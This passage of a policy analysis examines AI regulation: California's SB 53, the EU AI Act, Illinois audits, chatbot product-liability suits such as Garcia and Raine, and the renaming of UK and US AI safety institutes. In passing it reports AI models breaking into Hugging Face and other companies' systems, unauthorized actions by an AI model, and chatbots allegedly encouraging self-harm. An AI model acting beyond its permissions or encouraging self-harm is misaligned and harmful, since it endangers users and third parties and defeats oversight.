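OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law it once lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost could create a "moat" that protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point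 about cost in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

### Europe's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is modelled on EU product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that products such as toys and lifts meet safety requirements before selling them. The Act applies this approach to "high-risk" AI systems, but it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It can therefore regulate a discriminatory hiring tool as a hazard, whereas SB 53 does not address hiring.

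The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't include a number of deaths. To decide which models to cover, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

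A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people.

Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

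The European reporting rules have a much lower threshold than the American ones. An incident counts as "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to a single death, so each of the 60 suicides might require a report, though it could be hard to prove that a chatbot contributed. The code also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The break-ins fit this description better than SB 53's, although a company could argue that a breach was not serious or that the rule did not apply to an unreleased model.

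Companies that follow the code still decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, much as they do under SB 53. But the European Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

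The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. For models on sale before the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules.

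### Are numbers a good way to define catastrophe?

Numbers make it easier to tell whom a law covers. A company knows its revenue and can estimate how much computing a model will need. When California's technology department recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model or developer, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a developer can determine before training if the definition applies, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

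The number for harm is less helpful, because a developer assessing a new model has to predict how many people might die in a future attack. SB 53 specifies the size of the harm, but its only standard for likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". Two companies could agree that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack of that size and still disagree about whether the law covered the risk. When the FDA assessed saccharin, by contrast, it estimated how many cancers the sweetener might cause per 10,000 people.

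Treating catastrophes separately still makes sense because lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. A company can compensate one victim's family, but it might go bankrupt long before it compensated the families of 10,000. A narrow law also lets officials concentrate on the few companies whose models are most likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters can fairly add that other laws already deal with individual injuries.

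This reasoning justifies leaving the 60 suicides to other laws, though only if those laws work, but not waiting for more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before requiring a report. Reporting rules exist partly to warn officials while they can still prevent a disaster, and the attack on Hugging Face was such a warning. California could keep its thresholds for deciding which risks companies must manage, and also require reports of smaller incidents that suggest those risks are growing. SB 1047 took this approach.

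Critics also object that companies assess their own risk. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to the California State Assembly. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In a report cited by KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

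A precise figure in a statute can make the law look stricter than it is, because each company still decides how likely a catastrophe may be before it has to act. Numerical definitions did not cause this problem, since Europe's code also lets companies set their own limits and does not define catastrophe by a death toll.

### What Illinois's audits change

Without audits, officials have few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute fits that prediction. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied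 (Fortune, 2026).

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again may have a reason to be lenient.

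The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that fails to get an audit can face the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident.

The main improvement in the Illinois law is that a developer cannot decide alone what the auditor sees. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An Illinois auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including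 unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may still make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

State officials will see less than the auditor does. The law lets the developer redact the attorney general's copy of the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full report on request.

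The audits also let the developer set the threshold for acceptable risk. If a company's framework allows it to release a model with up to a 1 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the auditor can check whether the company measured the risk as promised and stayed within that limit. Following the limit would count as compliance even if the auditor thought it was reckless.

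## Chatbots as defective products, 2024 to 2026

Families who blame a chatbot for a death cannot sue under the catastrophe laws of California, New York or Illinois. They have instead sued under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective goods. It has no single-incident rule, so one injured person is enough for a case. A federal judge ruled in 2025 that a chatbot app could count as a product, but no jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot's design was defective.

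### How a jury decides that a product is defective

Under strict product liability, a company may owe compensation even if it was careful. The injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury. A design defect is present in every unit, unlike a mistake in a single unit, such as a cracked bottle. American courts have two main tests for design defects.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal use. Jurors know without an engineer's help that a car should not explode at a traffic light. But they may not know how safe a newer or more complicated product should be, so California's courts restrict this test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience.

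Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the company could reasonably have used. A lawnmower without a guard is defective if a cheap guard would prevent most injuries without making the mower worse at cutting grass. Many states make the injured person prove that such an alternative existed. Since a 1978 case about a forklift-like loader, California has required the company to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury.

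A well-designed product can still be defective if the company did not warn of a danger that it knew or could have known about and that users would not recognize.

A court can apply all these rules to a chatbot before any regulator has defined what a safe chatbot is. Even if a regulator has approved a product, its maker may still be liable. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who lost an arm after a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

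### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets users talk with invented characters, and he grew attached to one based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she alleged the app manipulated users by presenting itself as a real person and even a lover.

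Garcia first had to show that the app was a product. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product. The company argued that it provided a service. Privacy World reports that Garcia argued in the complaint, among other things, that the app had a definite appearance and place on a user's phone and that every copy was the same.

The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Courts had repeatedly dismissed claims that a song, film or game drove a young person to suicide. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company added that users had a right to receive what the characters said, and that the court order Garcia wanted would fundamentally change it.

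Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the app's failure to check users' ages, and Conway considered the harmful conversations possible only because of such defects. Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", though she let the company rely on its users' constitutional right to receive it.

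Conway was ruling on whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her distinction between design and expression is also hard to apply in some cases. A missing age check is clearly design and a single cruel sentence is clearly expression, but a decision to make every character talk like a devoted lover is arguably both.

The claims against Google also survived. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Google decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' model after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its words. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the later app was defective. Goldman objects that Conway could not, at this stage of the case, consider anything Google had since done to fix the problem.

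In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. The defendants agreed to settle on January 7, 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reports that the terms were not immediately available. No jury weighed the evidence in Garcia's case, and other judges don't have to follow the ruling because no higher court reviewed it.

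### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint*, filed that August, that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations.

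The Raines rely on both design tests. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. To show that a safer design was possible, they say OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that's accurate, the argument is strong, because OpenAI could hardly call the technology impractical. But recognizing a request for song lyrics is easier than recognizing despair, and ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager might do harm.

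*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* includes separate claims for failure to warn. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

In February 2026 a California court put Raine and eleven similar cases under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. One of the dead was Zane Shamblin, 23, whose family blames changes introduced with the model GPT-4o. When he indicated it was time to end his life, ChatGPT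 replied with an affectionate farewell. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) put challenges to the complaints on hold, which delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The group was still growing in October, when Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Some other cases concern people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief in conspiracies against him, and both estates have sued. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause one of the suits because of the overlapping state litigation, but the judge refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In Florida, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025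 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

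Courts can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But to ask for the order, she had to know that she was in danger and from whom.

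### States that sue over promises of safety

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued the company on October 14.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that in the eight October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Their examples range from encouraging suicide to giving bad tax advice. They also cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Iowa separately makes a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. States may therefore be able to sue under consumer-protection law over an incident that California officials decided was not reportable under SB 53.

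In these suits, the threshold is what the company itself claimed, as it was for many medicines under the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act. The approach still has the weakness it had then, because a company that promises less is harder to sue for deception.

### California's companion-chatbot law and the FTC

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion" chatbots, which give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots. The company must make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was.

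The company must also have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

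Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law sets no maximum failure rate for the protocol, so a chatbot could miss many suicidal users even if the company followed the law. Those users' families could still bring a product liability claim.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from users' attention and what they tell parents. The FTC can compel answers in such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry helps the FTC obtain evidence, most of which the companies hold, but it does not set a safety standard or provide compensation.

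### Federal liability proposals

The Trump administration has supported lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak to address harm by AI agents, partly because a model's behaviour depends on both the developer and the customer using it.

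Several members of Congress want to write the answer into federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*). It would judge designs by the reasonable-alternative-design test. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the text to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually favours business, so the proposal is less radical than its subject might suggest. Companies that deploy someone else's AI could be liable for misusing or altering it, but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product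 Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). By contrast, the RISE Act, as PYMNTS describes it, would give some protection to developers who published their models' specifications, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for checking the output of AI tools.

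After the break-ins of 2026, attention moved from harm to users to harm to outsiders. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On October 7 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is one such third party, since it was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack. None of these proposals is law. Democrats are preparing further bills on liability after winning both chambers of Congress in November, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

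### When the company cannot pay

Five days after Trahan released the draft, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, as Futurism noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company. Lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property are paid first, and people with injury claims share what is left with the other creditors. If 60 families had each won $5 million from a company whose only asset sold for $32 million, they would receive at most 11 cents on the dollar, and less once lenders and lawyers had been paid.

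A chatbot can also stay in service after its maker can no longer pay damages. Buyers in bankruptcy sales can often get a court to free them from the seller's old debts. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

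Compulsory insurance or a second defendant with money would make compensation more reliable. Google was a defendant in Garcia's case, and under the AI LEAD Act a deployer could not escape a lawsuit by pointing to an insolvent developer. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a start-up that expects either to succeed or to close, whereas a rule that applies before release binds the company whether or not it later has money to pay damages.

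### Europe's new directive

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to apply it. The directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

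A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the people the product is for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The words "entitled to" matter because users may expect too little. A teenager who knows that chatbots often give bad advice is still entitled to expect one that doesn't encourage self-harm.

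The harms include death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not discrimination by itself. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove that somebody was at fault, including in some discrimination cases. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

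The person suing still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

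Disclosure could matter a great deal in chatbot cases. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that Character Technologies had called her son's final messages trade secrets and kept her from seeing them.

| | US design-defect law | California's SB 243 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Mainly death and physical injury | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content shown to minors; mistaking a chatbot for a person | Death, injury, recognized psychological harm, damage to property or private data |
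| Threshold | An ordinary consumer's expectations, or a reasonable safer design | A published protocol, with no required success rate | The safety people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires |
| Burden of proof | Plaintiff, but in California the company must justify a design that caused injury | Plaintiff must show a violation and an injury | Claimant, with presumptions the company can rebut |
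| Decider | Usually a jury | The company writes the protocol; a court judges violations | A national court |

Separating a product from its content is also a problem in European law. The directive's preamble does not count information, such as the text of an e-book, as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old law that a newspaper was not defective because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company might compare a chatbot's medical advice to that column, and judges will have to decide whether the comparison holds. It seems weak, since the chatbot generates its advice for one person in response to their questions.

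Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, a year before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although national judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. The old rules continue to cover products already on the market, so a chatbot released in November 2026 could fall under them until its developer substantially changes it.

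### Objections to product liability

In California, a product only has to be a substantial factor in a harm, so a plaintiff does not have to prove that a chatbot was the sole cause of a suicide. A state law in force since January 2026 also prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. Critics argue that nobody can show what caused a suicide. The same difficulty arises in lawsuits against social media companies, where the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Chatbot cases have better evidence than most, however, because there is often a record of everything the chatbot told the person.

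National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) makes a more technical version of the objection, that lawyers cannot trace a chatbot's answer to a specific piece of programming as they might trace a crash to a faulty brake. That makes it hard to identify which design choice was at fault. But a plaintiff may not need to, because an expert could run similar conversations with and without a safeguard and compare how often the chatbot encourages self-harm.

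The speech objection is harder to answer. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes Conway's doubt about this. If a higher court agrees with them, claims about missing age checks or parental controls would probably survive, but claims about what the chatbot said, which families care about most, would be at risk.

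Juries and judges may also disagree. Meta settled with state attorneys general over children's use of social media in August 2026. Three months later, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta and other companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The results don't contradict each other, because the parties and legal claims differed, but they give developers little guidance on what a safe design is. Chatbot developers may face similar uncertainty, since nine state courts are now considering many of the same claims against OpenAI. Supporters of product liability can reply that standards for cars also grew out of scattered verdicts, but that took decades, and a chatbot may change several times before one case reaches trial.

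Finally, liability could drive useful products off the market. American vaccine makers faced so many lawsuits in the 1980s that several stopped production. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting suits against manufacturers and creating a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025, which protected some teenagers but may have deprived others of a source of comfort. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

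The risk-utility test partly answers this objection because jurors must consider a design's benefits, which the FDA is not allowed to do for a food additive. A chatbot that helps thousands of lonely people could pass despite some failures, if no reasonable change would have prevented them. But jurors may give those benefits too little weight, because they will see the parents of the teenager who died and not the people the chatbot helped.

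## The renaming of government AI safety institutes, 2025 and 2026

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced institutes that would test the most capable AI models, often before release. Both institutes had "safety" in their names. Britain dropped the word in February 2025, and the United States followed in June. The American institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered officials to stop calling the technology "artificial intelligence".

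Neither legislature voted on any of these changes. No statute set either institute's remit in 2025, so a minister could decide which harms an institute would study and announce the decision in a press release. By contrast, Congress had to pass a law to spare saccharin from the Delaney Clause.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Three days before the British change, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In a passage that Khlaaf and West quote, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories.

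Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals, much as Stigler had argued about regulation in general. He wanted American AI to be free of ideological bias and feared that governments would use AI for censorship. He acknowledged that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window".

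Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on how countries should govern the technology together, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

### What Kyle told Parliament

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the staff's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". He was firmer in a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, writing that the institute "will not focus on" such issues. That wording sets a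 limit on future work as well as describing what the staff already did.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its founding remit, which included bias. The Independent notes that the remit still included AI's wider effects on society when he made the announcement. But he added a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

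Other parts of Kyle's department took over work on bias. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on methods for checking AI systems. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, doubted that this amounted to a plan. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because their software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

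The Dutch software was much simpler than a frontier model, so an institute that tests frontier models might have missed it under either name. Birtwistle's worry about responsibility is more convincing. Members of a parliamentary committee can question a minister who writes to them, which is accountability in Bovens's sense, although they cannot overrule him. But after the change, a member who asked the institute for evidence about biased models could expect it to reply that bias was another body's responsibility.

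### What the British institute published before and after

The institute's publications support part of Kyle's claim, since bias was already a small part of its published work a year before he excluded it. In February 2024 it discussed bias, citing image generators that drew mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person". But its first test results, published that May, covered five models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act on their own and the strength of their safeguards. Late in 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, concentrating on biology, cyberattacks and software development.

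Loss of control became more prominent after the renaming. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions was also about control. Both projects dealt with risks that can arise without a hostile person, although most people would expect a "security" problem to involve one.

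Some of the institute's later work concerned ordinary users. Its research agenda of May 2025 included AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour. Its researchers then helped run experiments with almost 77,000 people, which found that chatbots could shift political opinions and that methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In December 2025 the institute reported that a third of British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year.

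In practice, the institute works on more than crime and threats to the state. A British official could still learn something from it about whether chatbots make teenagers dependent on them. The topic most clearly dropped is bias, which is not among the risk areas in the 2025 agenda, so an official who wanted to know whether chatbots give worse advice to women would probably have to look elsewhere.

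### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

In the United States, officials changed the vocabulary before they changed the AI safety institute's name. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and since 2024 had worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

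On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

Lutnick's new center also did more work under the heading of national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role under its current name. The center is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems.

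The word "demonstrable" means that somebody has to show a risk is real before the center concentrates on it. OSHA faced a similar requirement after the benzene case. In June 2025 an official could have used the word to dismiss loss of control as speculation. That became much harder after AI models broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Biased hiring is also demonstrable, but it falls outside these evaluations because it is not a threat to national security.

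The remit also creates a conflict of interest. The center is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. If it found a serious fault in an American model, foreign regulators could cite that finding to justify the rules the center is meant to oppose.

Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, saw the center's focus on vulnerabilities and model testing as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security belonged together. He added that lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority.

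The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States and its partners had launched in 2024, later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium, and it describes the consortium's new focus as "AI innovation and adoption". The consortium's six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI could still study dangerous behaviour, but the members' stated purpose is now to help people use AI.

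### "Super intelligence"

The latest change came from an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Trump wanted the change because he thought "artificial" described the technology badly. "It's superior intelligence," he said, according to *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026).

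By the next day, NIST had renamed its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. By October 16, CAISI was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change had nothing to do with safety, a word the center had dropped from its name sixteen months earlier. It does not seem to have changed the center's work either. A partner page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, still gives the opening sentence of the older remit, which differs from the new one only in the center's name and in using "AI" instead of "SI".

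The new term could still cause legal trouble. Bostrom and others use "superintelligence" for machines that far exceed human abilities, and the fear of losing control is mainly about such machines. If officials also use it for a spam filter, they no longer have a separate word for the systems people are most worried about. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline in late November.

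| Name | In use from | Official reason for the name | Harms in the remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | To advance knowledge of AI safety | From bias and misinformation to loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute | February 2025 | To reflect its "essential remit" | Weapons, cyberattacks and other crime; possible risks from models themselves; not bias |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | To set standards for testing AI safety | "Risks of advanced AI", without a list |
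| CAISI | June 2025 | To end limits on innovators | "Demonstrable" national security risks |
| CAISSI | By October 2026 | "Artificial" is inaccurate | Same as CAISI |

### Who CAISSI answers to

An Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8, 2026, raised doubts about the center's independence. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House had recently become involved in the center's work and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

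The center was already in a weak position. In April it fired a new director within days of the appointment, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

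Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since an office can gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about its work. An informal arrangement is a particular problem because it may leave Congress no written instructions to examine.

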